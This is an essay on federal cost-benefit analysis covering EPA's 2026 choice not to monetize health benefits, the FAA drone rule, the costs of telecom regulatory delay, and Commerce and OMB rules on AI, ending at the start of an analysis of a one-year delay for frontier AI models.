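EPA announced the decision in a rule on combustion turbines, which burn gas to generate electricity or drive machinery such as pipeline compressors. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, limits emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form ozone and fine particles. EPA expected it to cover about 44 new turbines a year and to raise the cost of building or running only three of them.

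The final rule tightened EPA's 2006 limits for some turbines and loosened them only for large, efficient turbines that run at no more than 45 percent of their capacity over a year. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) described the rule as weakening pollution limits, which is only partly true. The rule is, however, much weaker than the Biden administration's 2024 proposal. Sabin Center's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes that the proposal relied far more on selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to break down NOx, and would have cut emissions much more.

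In EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency reported costs in dollars and pollution in tons.

| Effect | Stricter limits | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present value at 3% | $19.4 million cost | $53.2 million to $106.4 million saving |
| Change in NOx in 2032 | −578 tons | +282 to +563 tons |
| Deaths and illnesses | Described in words | Described in words |

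The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the large, efficient turbines companies will build. EPA estimated a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. It described how ozone and fine particles can cause asthma attacks, bronchitis and early death, but did not give a number of cases.

Those health effects are the reason for the rule. Under Circular A-4, agencies should identify the market failure that a rule corrects, and EPA said that turbine operators do not fully account for the harm their NOx does to other people's health. The agency therefore left the rule's main benefit, as well as any side benefits, out of the dollar total.

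### How EPA used to count the deaths

EPA converted tons of pollution into dollars in several steps. It first estimated how much a rule would change emissions. An air quality model then used weather and chemistry to estimate how concentrations would change where people live. EPA entered those changes into BenMAP, a program it developed in 2003 that combines them with population and health data.

Epidemiologists estimate the link between pollution and death by following large groups of people for years and comparing death rates in more and less polluted places, adjusting for differences such as smoking. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), a public radio report, cites the best-known of these studies, Harvard's Six Cities study, which ran from the 1970s to the 1990s. Researchers use the results to derive a concentration-response function, a formula for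 how much the risk of death changes with the concentration of particles.

For small changes, the calculation is roughly

deaths avoided = people × annual death rate × increase in death rate per microgram × fall in concentration.

Suppose a rule lowers fine particles by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre in a region with five million adults, 1 percent of whom die each year. If a study finds that each additional microgram raises the death rate by 0.7 percent, the rule prevents

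5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 × 0.1 = 35 deaths a year.

At $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $350 million. If another study puts the increase at 1.2 percent per microgram, the same rule prevents 60 deaths, worth $600 million. (All of these inputs are invented for the example.)

EPA often gave both kinds of result. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, explains that the agency reported separate estimates from two major studies and told readers not to average them, because nobody knew which was more likely to be right. BenMAP also produced percentiles for the number of deaths and their dollar value. EPA tested other assumptions too, such as the discount rate and the concentration below which particles might do no harm. In the 2000s it worked with OMB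 to survey experts about the uncertainty in the link between particles and death, then used their answers in dozens of analyses.

### EPA's case for stopping

EPA argued that it had given the public "a false sense of precision" by publishing single estimates "instead of just ranges." Because its analyses did report ranges, this is a weak criticism of them, but a fairer one of how the agency publicized them. When EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, its press release claimed "up to" 4,500 premature deaths prevented and "as much as" $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures are the top ends of the estimates, and readers could not learn the bottom ends from them.

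The remedy for that is to publish the whole range, as Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, told Bloomberg (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). He also called the uncertainty argument the latest of several strategies that industry and former officials have used to play down the benefits of reducing fine particles.

EPA had a better argument against its benefit-per-ton shortcut. Running a full air quality model is expensive, so for smaller rules the agency often multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average dollar value per ton. But the harm from a ton of NOx depends on where it is emitted, the weather and other chemicals in the air. An average works reasonably well for hundreds of sources across the country, because the differences tend to cancel out, but less well for the turbine rule, whose looser limit might apply to two to four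 turbines at sites not yet chosen.

Still, this is an argument against using one average figure for a few turbines. EPA could have calculated a low value for a remote site and a high value for a site near a city. The argument also does not apply to rules for which EPA runs the full model, but the agency stopped monetizing the benefits of those rules too.

EPA also argued that the effects have become harder to estimate as the air has become cleaner. It said it would investigate whether to separate the harm from pollution above the national air quality standards from the harm from pollution below them, which could mean leaving out the benefits of cleaning air that already meets the standards.

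Scientific evidence gives little support for treating the standard as a safe level. The law requires EPA to choose a standard with "an adequate margin of safety," and Resources for the Future notes that deciding what is adequate is a policy choice. When EPA set the 2024 standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, it wrote that studies continued to find a linear relationship between particle levels and deaths, with no threshold, though it acknowledged more uncertainty about the shape of that relationship below 8 micrograms. Some recent studies have found that an additional microgram does more harm in clean air than in dirty air, so a cautious analyst cannot assume that the old method overstates the benefits.

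The choice of a cut-off can decide the result. Suppose the air in the example improves from 8.5 to 8.4 micrograms. The rule prevents 35 deaths a year if there is no threshold, and none if particles are harmless below 9. If the rule costs $50 million a year and p is the probability that they are harmless below 9, it breaks even when

350 × (1 − p) = 50,

which gives p = 0.86. An official who rejected the rule on expected benefits would have to be at least 86 percent sure of a threshold that most of the expert reviews have not found.

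### The missing number in the turbine analysis

EPA wrote that it had followed Circular A-4, citing the 2003 version. It explained why it gave no dollar value, but it did not count illnesses and deaths or give a range for them. The Circular calls for both where possible. Tons of NOx measure pollution, so readers cannot tell from the emissions table how many people would become ill.

EPA also gave no break-even figure. The turbine rule's annual costs and savings were far below the $100 million that usually triggers a full RIA, so a long study of its health effects might not have been worth the money. But EPA could have calculated a break-even figure from numbers it had already published.

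Suppose both the pollution controls and the efficient turbines last thirty years, an assumption EPA itself used in parts of its work, and that the harm from a ton of NOx stays the same throughout. At a 3 percent discount rate, the stricter limits then cost about $6,500 for each ton they prevent. The looser limit saves about $11,300 for each ton it allows. (At 7 percent, the figures are about $7,200 and $8,800.)

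| Harm from one ton of NOx | Stricter limits | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $6,500 | Not worth the cost | Worth having |
| $6,500 to $11,300 | Worth the cost | Worth having |
| Above $11,300 | Worth the cost | Does more harm than good |

So both halves of the rule depend on the value that EPA declined to estimate. The calculation leaves out the ammonia that the controls release, about a tenth of a ton for each ton of NOx removed. Ammonia also forms particles, so counting it would make the stricter limits slightly less attractive.

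EPA was much less cautious about uncertainty in the costs. To estimate the savings from the looser limit, it assumed that gas would cost $3.43 per million Btu and that the turbines would run at 15 percent of capacity for thirty years. It based the number of new turbines on construction from 2020 to 2024, while acknowledging that data centres had since increased demand. It had no cost data for the controls that smaller turbines would probably use, so it used the cost of a more expensive technology. It published the results to three significant figures. Resources for the Future found only six lines in the document on uncertainty in the cost estimates, although EPA discussed the limits of its turbine data elsewhere.

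A larger problem with the net saving is that EPA counted thirty years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine, but counted the costs of the stricter limits, and all changes in pollution, only up to 2032. In the lower of its two scenarios, the looser limit adds 987 tons of NOx by then, but about 8,500 tons over the turbines' full lives. If EPA had also counted thirty years of costs for the stricter limits, the result would range from a net cost of about $10 million to a net saving of about $43 million, instead of a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. EPA thought it had probably overestimated the cost of those controls, so the true result may be better than this. But its concern about false precision applies as much to the net saving as to the value of avoiding asthma.

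### What the critics fear

Janet McCabe, who helped write air rules at EPA as an Obama appointee, argues that officials compare only what they can express in dollars, so they effectively ignore any effect without a dollar value (McCabe, in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). Her example is the 2024 rule on carbon pollution from power plants. EPA estimated that it would cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits from cleaner air, including about 1,200 fewer premature deaths. The benefits estimate did not include any effect on the climate.

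Repealing that rule costs the country more than $5 billion a year if the total includes the health benefits, but appears to save nearly $1 billion if it leaves them out. On these figures, repeal would have a net benefit only if the estimate of the health benefits were more than six times too high, and EPA did not claim an error that large when it changed its policy.

The 2024 standard for fine particles had an even larger margin. EPA estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 77 to one, which together imply a cost of about $600 million. At $10 million per statistical life, the standard would break even if it prevented about 60 deaths, and EPA's highest estimate was 4,500. An analyst could accept all of EPA's complaints about precision and still be confident that the benefits exceed the costs.

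Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University who headed OIRA under Biden, told radio reporters that a repeal can look good only because the agency has ignored its main consequence. Resources for the Future found examples when it studied repeals the first Trump administration was considering. Repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production, for instance, looked worthwhile when the researchers counted only the industry's savings, but had negative net benefits once they included the harm.

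EPA's spokespeople replied that the agency still considers health. Its press secretary, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026), said EPA recognizes the "clear and well-documented benefits" of reducing both pollutants and is still refining its economic methods. The agency has promised to seek peer review for any new method but has set no date for finishing one. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reports that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the change.

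McCabe's argument is slightly too strong, because an official can give weight to a benefit that is described but not monetized, as EPA did with mercury in 2023. But the official then has to decide how many asthma attacks are worth $10 million, without the estimate EPA used to supply.

### How much the law depends on these figures

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the outrage over the change, which EPA made in a routine rule. The best defence of the change is that decisions under the Clean Air Act often do not depend on monetized benefits. For new turbines, the Act requires EPA to identify the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated," taking into account its cost, energy requirements and environmental effects other than air pollution. EPA can apply that test without putting a dollar value on prevented deaths. When it sets national air quality standards,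 EPA is not allowed to consider cost.

Resources for the Future concedes that in many cases the estimates in an RIA cannot be the legal basis for a rule. A court could therefore uphold the turbine limits even if it found the economic analysis poor. For the same reason, EPA could have kept publishing the health figures without having to rely on them.

But the analysis also helps officials and the public compare alternatives. EPA evaluated four options for its 2014 power plant proposal and reported the net benefits of each. If EPA doesn't assign a dollar value to benefits, the only total left to compare is cost, and the weakest option will usually cost the least.

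The legal defence is also weaker if EPA uses the cost savings to justify a repeal. An agency that relies on dollar figures for savings has to explain why it gave none for the benefits lost. A federal court ruled in 2008 that a wide range of estimates for carbon did not justify valuing it at zero. HealthDay reports that some legal experts expect the change to make repeals harder to defend in court.

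### Greenhouse gases

OMB had already told agencies in May 2025 to avoid putting a dollar value on the damage from greenhouse gases unless a statute required it, and even then to do only the minimum required. That guidance carried out one of Trump's executive orders on energy.

Caution about monetizing benefits is easier to justify for greenhouse gases than for fine particles. A ton of carbon dioxide affects the climate for centuries, so its estimated cost depends heavily on the discount rate and on whether the analyst counts harm in other countries. Most of the deaths that a US rule prevents by reducing fine particles would have occurred in the United States within years of exposure, and researchers can compare death rates before and after the air improves. EPA nevertheless ended up treating the two much the same way.

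The greenhouse gas guidance was in place when EPA repealed its endangerment finding in early 2026. In that 2009 finding, the agency had concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the basis for its climate limits on vehicles. The guidance gave EPA no reason to weigh a dollar estimate of the climate damage against the savings from repeal. Opponents also lacked a dollar estimate. In the Earthjustice article *As Doctors See the Costs of Climate Change*, Knoblauch (2026) warns that the repeal will harm millions of people, but readers cannot compare that number with the savings without knowing how badly each person would be harmed.

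The two policies have the greatest effect when they apply to the same rule. The 2024 power plant rule had two main benefits, less climate damage and fewer deaths from air pollution. The 2025 guidance discourages agencies from monetizing the first, and the 2026 policy stops EPA from monetizing the second. An analysis of repealing the rule that followed both policies would monetize the industry's savings but almost none of the lost benefits.

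### Later rules and lawsuits

According to an internal email obtained by The New York Times, EPA planned to use the turbine rule's new language in the analysis for every proposal from its air office, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants. By September 2026, EPA had gone ahead with its rollback of the power plant rules. *EPA power plant emissions rollback challenged by former officials in both parties* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reports that a former Republican head of EPA called the rollback a threat to public health and that opponents had already gone to court.

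OIRA has less time to question such omissions under the 28-day and 14-day limits in OMB's October 2025 memo. A reviewer who thinks an agency should estimate the deaths a repeal would cause must request and receive the estimate within that time.

There is no sign of a lawsuit against the turbine rule itself. In mid-2026 EPA corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule's text (EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026)).

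EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles has survived so far. In November 2025 EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down, arguing that the Biden administration had skipped steps Congress required. In June 2026 the court refused, and also rejected challenges from Republican states and business groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. The next month, another federal court ordered EPA to decide by February 6, 2027 which parts of the country meet the standard (Jones 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). Areas that fail will need plans for cleaner air, even if EPA doesn't put a dollar value on the lives saved.

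## New technology in federal analyses: small drones and advanced AI

EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to cleaner air even though it had decades of health data. An agency regulating a technology that barely exists has no comparable data. Nobody has bought the product yet, so the agency has no prices or sales to study, and the people who know most about the product usually hope to sell it.

### Lost innovation as a cost

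OMB recognized in both the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 that a rule can impose a substantial cost by discouraging innovation, and that agencies may only be able to describe this cost in words.

In its 2003 text, OMB also warned that people may adopt a new technology more slowly if regulators take a long time to approve it. It told analysts to ask how technology would have developed without the rule, the approach used in the baseline for the heaters.

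Delaying an invention costs much less than preventing it. Suppose the cheaper heater from the earlier example would save households $80 million a year. If an approval process delays it by two years, households lose $160 million before discounting. If the rule keeps it off the market permanently, they lose $80 million every year, which is worth about $2.7 billion today at a 3 percent discount rate. Both figures assume that the heater works. If only one such design in four succeeds, the expected losses are $40 million and about $670 million. An agency that writes only that a rule "may reduce innovation" doesn't tell the reader whether it means delay or prevention.

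### The 2015 drone proposal

The Transportation Department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to estimate the value of a new industry when it wrote its rule on small drones. Existing rules banned commercial drone flights unless the aircraft had an airworthiness certificate or the FAA granted an exemption. The agency began work on a new rule in 2005, and Congress told it in 2012 to decide which drones could fly safely. In February 2015, the FAA proposed allowing commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds if the operator passed a test and kept the drone in sight.

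The benefits of this rule were therefore those that the older rules had prevented. The baseline included a small amount of commercial drone use, because the FAA was already granting exemptions. By August 2016 it had approved more than 5,500 commercial drones that way.

The FAA's economic analysis, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regulatory Evaluation* (Thurston, 2015), gave no total for the benefits because the agency could not "reasonably predict how the market will develop." The analysis discussed four possible markets instead.

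| Market | Figures given | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial photography | None | Savings vary too much from job to job |
| Precision agriculture | $5 to $15 saved per acre of high-yielding corn | How many farmers would use drones |
| Police, search and rescue | $550 an hour saved by one police agency | How many helicopter flights drones could replace |
| Bridge inspection | 45,000 suitable inspections a year, at $3,250 each with a special crane | What an inspection by drone would cost |

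The farming figure is large because it multiplies a small saving by all harvested US cropland. Thurston noted that the United States had about 310 million acres of it and wrote that, at $5 an acre, the rule could save "billions of dollars." The total is about $1.5 billion, which assumes that every farmer saves $5 on every acre. The $5 came from a 1997 work on fertilizer for high-yielding corn, and corn covers less than a third of that land. Some farmers were also already getting similar pictures from manned aircraft, so only the additional savings from drones could count as a benefit of the rule.

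Bridge inspections cost $146 million a year (45,000 inspections at $3,250 each). That is a ceiling on the savings from drones, since it treats drone inspections as free. The FAA suspected that the $3,250 figure, which came from industry, was too low, because it had found prices ten times as high. It also thought the requirement to keep the drone in sight might prevent drones from replacing some cranes.

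The police agency had saved only $5,500 by flying drones for ten hours over six months, a rate of $11,000 a year. The FAA acknowledged that, under the proposed rule, drones could not replace most police helicopter flights.

These examples make it plausible that the benefits were large, but they do not provide an estimate. The FAA did predict the market when it calculated costs, using a forecast of the number of drones to estimate how many people would take the test and pay the registration fee. It could have used the same forecast, with a range of savings per drone, to estimate the benefits roughly.

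### One life saved

The FAA made two arguments for the proposal that did not depend on the size of the market. One was that operators would enter the business only if they expected revenue to exceed costs, so private benefits would exceed private costs even if only one drone made a profit. This is true almost by definition, but it covers only the operator and the customer, and leaves out people on the ground who might dislike the noise, lose some privacy, or be hit by a falling drone.

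The other was a break-even claim. From 2004 to 2012, 95 people died climbing cell towers and similar structures. If a drone replaced one climber who would otherwise have died, the benefit would be $9.2 million, the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life at the time. Thurston wrote that this benefit alone would exceed the rule's cost, which implies that the rule would cost less than $9.2 million over the five years of the analysis.

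Ninety-five deaths in nine years is about 53 in five years, so the rule would have to prevent only about 2 percent of them to break even. But many of the climbers fell while doing construction work, which a small drone cannot do. Thurston described one case where a drone could have done the work, a man who fell 150 feet in Indiana in 2008 while photographing antennas, but did not count the others. If only five of the 53 deaths happened during inspections, the rule would have to prevent a fifth of those.

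The evidence on manned flights was more limited. The FAA reviewed 17 accidents and incidents in aerial photography from 2005 to 2009 and found two in which a drone could have done the job. Both involved helicopters photographing houses, and nobody was hurt in either.

The drone industry's trade body, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, gave a much larger estimate. It forecast an economic impact of $13.6 billion in the first three years after drones joined ordinary air traffic, and $82 billion by 2025. It also claimed that each day of delay cost the country $27 million. That is $9.9 billion a year, more than twice the forecast's yearly average for the first three years, so the daily figure must include growth expected much later.

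Economic impact is also the wrong measure for an RIA. It generally counts money spent and jobs created, although much of the money would otherwise have been spent elsewhere and many of the workers would have had other jobs. Thurston neither supported nor endorsed the forecast, and pointed out that it assumed unrestricted airspace and covered all drones, only a fraction of which would be small. The FAA was less careful in public when it issued the final rule in June 2016. According to JD Supra (2016), the agency said that "the rule" could generate more than $82 billion over ten years, by industry estimates.

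In its 2023 Circular, OMB advised agencies to consult both the people a rule will affect and people with special knowledge of the subject. In a new industry, these are often the same people. The FAA got much of its information from an advisory committee and industry experts, and had few other sources. The agency published its assumptions and asked for better data, which gave outsiders a chance to correct them.

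### The final drone rule and the market

The FAA published the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) on June 28, and this time it estimated the benefits. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, the FAA estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for drone services and what they would actually pay, and then subtracted certain other costs. It used two forecasts of the number of drones, prepared separately and at different times.

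American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation*, a think tank's digest of federal rules, gives the totals for the first five years.

| Forecast | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $785 million | $353 million | $432 million |
| High | $9.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |

The high estimate of benefits is about twelve times the low one. A range that wide makes a poor forecast, but the analysis is still useful because benefits exceed costs in both cases. More drones bring both more costs and more benefits, so an error in the size of the fleet can change net benefits greatly but may not change their sign. The same was true of the baseline in the camera rule. Still, the market could have been smaller than the low case, since the two forecasts are not upper and lower bounds.

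The new costs also undermine the claim about saving one life. At $9.2 million per life, the rule would have to save 39 lives to cover $353 million in costs, almost three-quarters of the tower deaths expected in five years. In the high case it would have to save 272, about five times the expected number of tower deaths. The 2015 and 2016 totals may not count exactly the same costs, but the case for the final rule clearly depended on the value of drone services, not safety.

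Demand was hard to predict even a year ahead. The FAA counted about 110,000 registered commercial drones at the end of 2017. It forecast about 159,000 by the end of 2018, but the actual number was about 277,000. A market did develop quickly, but registrations do not measure how much better off anyone was. To estimate that, an economist needs to know how many customers would have stayed if drone services had cost more.

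### What delay cost telephone customers

Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made that kind of estimate for voice mail and cellular phones in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). He estimated what Americans had lost because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the courts kept both services off the market for years.

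His method treats a missing product as one with a price so high that nobody buys it. Economists call the lowest such price the virtual price. When the product arrives, its price in effect falls from the virtual price to the actual one, and buyers gain accordingly. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the gain is the area of a triangle:

gain = ½ × (virtual price − actual price) × quantity sold.

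For voice mail from local telephone companies, Hausman estimated a virtual price of about $13 a month on this assumption, against an average price of $8. With 16 million subscribers, the gain is

½ × ($13 − $8) × 12 × 16 million = $480 million a year.

Nobody observes the virtual price, so Hausman inferred it from sales in eighteen states from 1991 to 1994, where the monthly price ranged from $2.80 to $11. Simply comparing prices and sales can mislead, because companies may charge more where the service is popular. He therefore used prices in other states to isolate the price changes caused by the cost of the technology, which all the states shared. This doubled his estimate of the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. A 1 percent increase in price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 percent.

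He thought the straight line made the estimate too low, because some customers would have paid far more than $13. A small business that didn't want to miss calls might otherwise have needed a second line, at about $25 a month. With a curved demand line his estimate rose to $1.27 billion a year, and with a virtual price of $25 it was $2.1 billion. The plausible range is therefore $480 million to $2.1 billion, and about half of that spread comes from changing the curve alone.

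The curved version is very sensitive to the elasticity. If changes in income don't matter, the gain equals

customers' spending ÷ (elasticity − 1).

Customers gain about 1.6 times what they spend if the elasticity is 1.61. Hausman's standard error was 0.52. They gain about 11 times what they spend if the elasticity is one standard error lower, at 1.09, and about 0.9 times if it is one standard error higher, at 2.13. The formula gives an infinite gain if the elasticity is 1 or below.

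Cellular phones had this problem, with an elasticity of only 0.51 in the thirty largest metropolitan areas. Hausman avoided the infinite result by measuring the gain from market growth since 1985, and got $49.8 billion a year. The straight-line method gave $24.2 billion. After allowing for customers who were already paying as much as $125 a month, he settled on a range of $31 billion to $50 billion.

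Hausman valued the delay by estimating what the services would have been worth if companies had offered them earlier. AT&T applied to offer voice mail in 1981, but local companies could not introduce it until 1990. He puts the delay at five to seven years in his detailed account, and at about ten years when he counts from AT&T's first proposals. He assumed that older technology would have made the service 50 percent more expensive, which reduces the loss to about $1.1 billion for 1988.

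Cellular technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service did not begin until 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T, its rivals or both. If cellular had already been well established by 1983, at a higher price than in 1994, customers would have gained $33.5 billion that year. If early phones had also been less useful and demand only half as great, they would have gained $16.7 billion. Hausman put the total loss from the delay at close to $100 billion, and an earlier study had estimated $85 billion.

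### Why nobody could have known in advance

Hausman needed years of sales at different prices, but there were no sales while the FCC was deciding. An analyst at that time would have had to rely on forecasts, which were very poor. When the courts broke up AT&T in the early 1980s, an AT&T forecast put the number of cellular subscribers in 1999 at about one million, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

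Hausman's estimate for 1983 works out at about $76 a month per subscriber, or $912 million a year for one million subscribers. So an official who knew the right value per subscriber, but trusted the inventor's forecast of subscriber numbers, would have put the yearly loss at less than a tenth of Hausman's lowest estimate for 1983.

Forecasts can also be too high. Hausman mentions failed services such as picture phones and the information gateways that many local telephone companies offered. Consumers lost almost nothing when these were delayed. A regulator will overestimate the loss from delaying the next invention by looking only at cellular phones, and underestimate it by looking only at picture phones. If one delayed service in ten is worth $1.27 billion a year and the rest are worth nothing, the expected loss from delaying each is $127 million a year.

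His study also estimates what consumers lost but not the harm the FCC was trying to prevent. The FCC worried that AT&T would use money from ordinary telephone customers to subsidize voice mail and undercut its competitors. Hausman accepted that this concern had some merit but complained that the FCC never compared it with consumers' losses. He had also testified for local telephone companies in a related FCC proceeding, which is a reason to check his assumptions, though he reports them openly enough for a reader to do so.

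*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* compares one company's new services in Indiana before and after the state relaxed its regulation. After the change, the company created services at three times the old rate, and approval delays almost disappeared. A simulation suggested that the company would have introduced twelve times as many services if the state had used the newer system from the start. The study counts services but doesn't measure their value, and it covers only one company in one state. Unlike Hausman's method, though, it accounts for services that a company never proposes because it expects a long wait.

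Agencies often do not analyze delay of this kind, because they have to write an RIA when they issue a major rule but not when they go ten years without issuing one. Neither the FAA nor the FCC had to publish a yearly estimate of the cost of its delay.

### Federal rules on advanced AI

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules on advanced AI. Both carried out parts of Joe Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

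The cloud proposal, from January 2024, would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The benefit would have been prevented attacks, which raises the same problem TSA had with body scanners. The companies might also have lost business, because customers who disliked the checks could rent from a foreign company instead. Attackers could do the same, so the more customers left to avoid the checks, the smaller the security benefit would be.

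The September 2024 reporting proposal would have required the developers of the most powerful models and the owners of the largest computing clusters to tell the government about their work, including the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department estimated the burden at about 5,000 hours a year and gave no dollar value for the benefit. At $100 an hour, the paperwork would cost $500,000 a year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the rule would break even if the information saved one life every twenty years.

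That threshold is very low, but it reflects only paperwork costs. The cost could be far higher if the government leaked a developer's trade secrets, or if companies kept their models small to avoid reporting. A report also saves nobody unless an official acts on it, and the action would have its own costs. The proposal resembles the derivatives rule that the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2013, which was partly meant to collect missing data. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized either proposal.

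Commerce had gone further a week earlier. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public could comment. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule also limited the total computing power that exporters could send to particular countries, with separate arrangements for data centre operators that met BIS's security conditions.

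BIS described both kinds of benefit qualitatively in the rule's introduction. For security, it cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also expected AI to improve access to healthcare, education and food. It tried to preserve those gains by exempting trusted users, and it delayed compliance until May 15, 2025 so that companies could prepare and comment.

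Such a description helps explain the rule's design but not its strictness. It does not show whether halving a country's limit would have prevented more harm than it caused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official record for the rule lists no separate supporting documents, such as an RIA, although agencies sometimes put their analysis in the rule itself.

Export controls also escape some of the checks that apply to other rules. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual duty to take comments before a rule takes effect, and from ordinary court review of agency reasoning. Companies therefore could not challenge the diffusion rule in the way business groups challenged the SEC's rule on share purchases. The exemption in Executive Order 12866 is narrower. It covers rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting non-defence goods, and most AI chips are commercial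 products.

### The withdrawal

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that executives of chip and AI companies said the diffusion rule would stymie development. European officials feared losing access to chips they needed. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation.

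A year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a legal decision of May 12, 2026, GAO found that Commerce had announced a repeal but had not taken the steps to complete one. Commerce argued that its press release was only the start of that process. GAO disagreed about the refusal to enforce, concluding that it was final, affected every company under the rule, and was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

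Repealing a major rule normally requires an RIA too, but Commerce achieved nearly the same result with an instruction to its enforcement staff, for which GAO found no public comment or other procedure. The United States changed its policy on AI exports twice in four months, and officials cited American leadership in technology both times. Even a rough published estimate of lost chip sales would have given the two administrations a specific figure to debate.

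Nobody can now study this rule's effects the way Hausman studied those of telephone regulation. Commerce dropped the rule before most of its requirements applied, so there are no years of data on licences, refusals and lost sales.

In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the White House science office, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) recommend that the government hold off on AI mandates and rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while researchers collect evidence. They argue that waiting has an option value because early mandates impose irreversible costs.

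This is the real options argument from the 2003 Circular, and it depends on which mistake is harder to undo. The diffusion rule is a partial counterexample, since Commerce abandoned it within months. Companies could not recover what they had spent preparing for it, but they did not have to operate under it for a decade, as telephone companies did under the FCC's decisions. Waiting also preserves the government's options only if the harm it is waiting to learn about is reversible, and the theft of model weights, for example, is not.

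### AI that agencies use themselves

OMB asks for more direct evidence when an agency wants to use AI in its own work. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The memo covers federal agencies and does not regulate the companies that develop AI.

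Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and its expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. It must also cover the costs and the possible harm to the people affected. The agency must keep monitoring the system once it is in use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements but must give reasons in writing.

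As under Circular A-4, a description of the benefits can be enough when an agency cannot quantify them. The memo does not require a dollar value, a break-even figure or proof that the benefits exceed the costs. An agency could meet the memo's requirement by explaining convincingly why a system should reduce waiting times.

But the agency is in a much better position than the FAA was in 2015, because the system already exists. If it wants to use AI to sort disability claims, it can run the system on 1,000 old claims and compare its errors and speed with those of the staff. If the staff made 60 errors and the system makes 45, the agency can weigh a measured benefit of 15 fewer errors against the system's price. An agency that delays the release of a new model cannot run a similar test on the medicines that scientists might have discovered with it.

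## Applying the rules to claimed AI benefits and catastrophic risk

An agency can test an AI system on old cases before buying it, but it would have to rely on forecasts to regulate the most advanced models. Suppose an agency proposed that developers hold each new frontier model, meaning one more capable than any already released, for a year after training while outside evaluators test it. There are published forecasts of the losses a delay might cause and the harms it might prevent, and Circular A-4 sets out what an agency should ask about both.

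### The ledger for a one-year delay

Most of the claimed benefits of AI appear in this analysis as costs, because the rule postpones them.

| Effect of the rule | Entry | What an analyst could report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, computing and staff time | Cost | Dollars, from company budgets |
| A year without the model's services | Forgone benefit, a cost | Dollars, within a wide range |
| Later medical discoveries | Forgone benefit, a cost | Rough scenarios or a description |
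| A less careful foreign developer gets ahead | Side effect, a cost | A description |
| Customers move from one American company to another | Mostly a transfer | Little or nothing in the total |
| Fewer break-ins and other ordinary accidents | Benefit | Dollars, from past incidents |
| Lower chance of a catastrophe | Benefit | A break-even figure |
| Knowledge gained from the tests | Benefit | A description |

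The baseline has to include delays that would happen anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports a training delay at the AI company Anthropic. If a rule requires a twelve-month delay but developers would wait four months without it, the rule adds only eight months, and the analyst should count the costs and benefits of those eight.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind that report, adds that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. A requirement to admit evaluators would therefore change little at Anthropic while that arrangement lasts. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when a competitor pulls ahead, so current practice is only a starting point for the baseline.

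### Testing the claimed benefit

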